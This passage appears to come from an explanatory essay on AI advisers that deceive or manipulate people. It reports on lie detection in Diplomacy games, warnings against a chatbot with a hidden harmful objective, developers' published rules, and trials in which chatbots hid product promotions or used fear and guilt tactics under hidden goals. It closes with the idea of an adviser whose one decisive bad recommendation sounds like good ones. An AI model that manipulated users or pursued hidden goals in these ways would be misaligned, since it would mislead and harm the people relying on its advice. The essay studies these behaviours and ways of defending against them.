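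- *Bait* is how much the recipient would gain by following the proposal instead of their own plan, if the proposer kept the promise.
- *Switch* is how much worse the recipient would do after following the proposal if the proposer broke the promise instead of keeping it.
- *Edge* is how much the proposer would gain if the recipient followed the proposal and the proposer then broke the promise.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to move an army away from the border and promises to attack Turkey. Italy would gain 2 points if Austria kept its word but lose 5 if Austria attacked Italy instead. The bait is the 2-point gain, and the switch is the 7-point difference between the two outcomes. A classifier combined these quantities with the wording of the message to judge whether the message was a lie.

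Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the classifier on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which were lies according to their senders. It flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19 of them (95 per cent), but it caught only 23.8 per cent of the lies. A language model asked to judge the messages directly caught 55 per cent of the lies but wrongly flagged 412 honest messages.

Two-thirds of the lies that the classifier missed contained no proposal it could analyse. In a second set of games, which included Cicero as a player, about 73 per cent of the messages the classifier flagged were deceptive. The researchers have not tested whether the classifier's warnings would help people during a game.

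This defence works only if people have a model of the situation that they can trust. A chess player with an independent engine could check a suspicious recommendation in seconds, but would then hardly need the original adviser. Someone choosing a career has no comparable way to calculate what each option is worth.

Warnings about manipulation can also help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them began to see on-screen warnings that identified its tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw none. In the bargaining studies, casting doubt on an algorithm similarly made people less inclined to go along with its prices.

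These warnings were unusually well informed because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, and a real user would not have access to a hostile adviser's plan. When two human annotators tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them.

### What developers ask of their models

Some AI developers have published rules that would forbid this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have, and to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

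In its Model Spec, as of late 2025, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. It also tells them not to steer users toward their own agenda, and discourages emotional reliance on them. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model and its tests, includes results on harmful manipulation.

The trials give some reason to doubt that models would resist an instruction to manipulate people. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with similar results for each. Hiding the promotion from customers is hard to reconcile with a rule against manipulation, even though a shop can reasonably ask a chatbot to recommend its products and an unwanted ebook does little harm.

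Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt in Gemini 3 Pro's conversations about public policy. The tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of its replies when the researchers told it to use them. They still appeared in 8.8 per cent when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use them, and had been told not to deceive people. Neither figure measures how often the model would manipulate someone without a hidden goal.

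There is less evidence about the other rules. Most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected contained no hedge, but those answers came from open-weight models, not Claude or ChatGPT. None of these trials measured whether models encourage people to rely on them more than those people would want on reflection.

Counting manipulative tactics may also be a poor way to measure the danger. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. An adviser that gives good advice until the decisive moment might not need any of them, because its one bad recommendation could sound just like the good ones.
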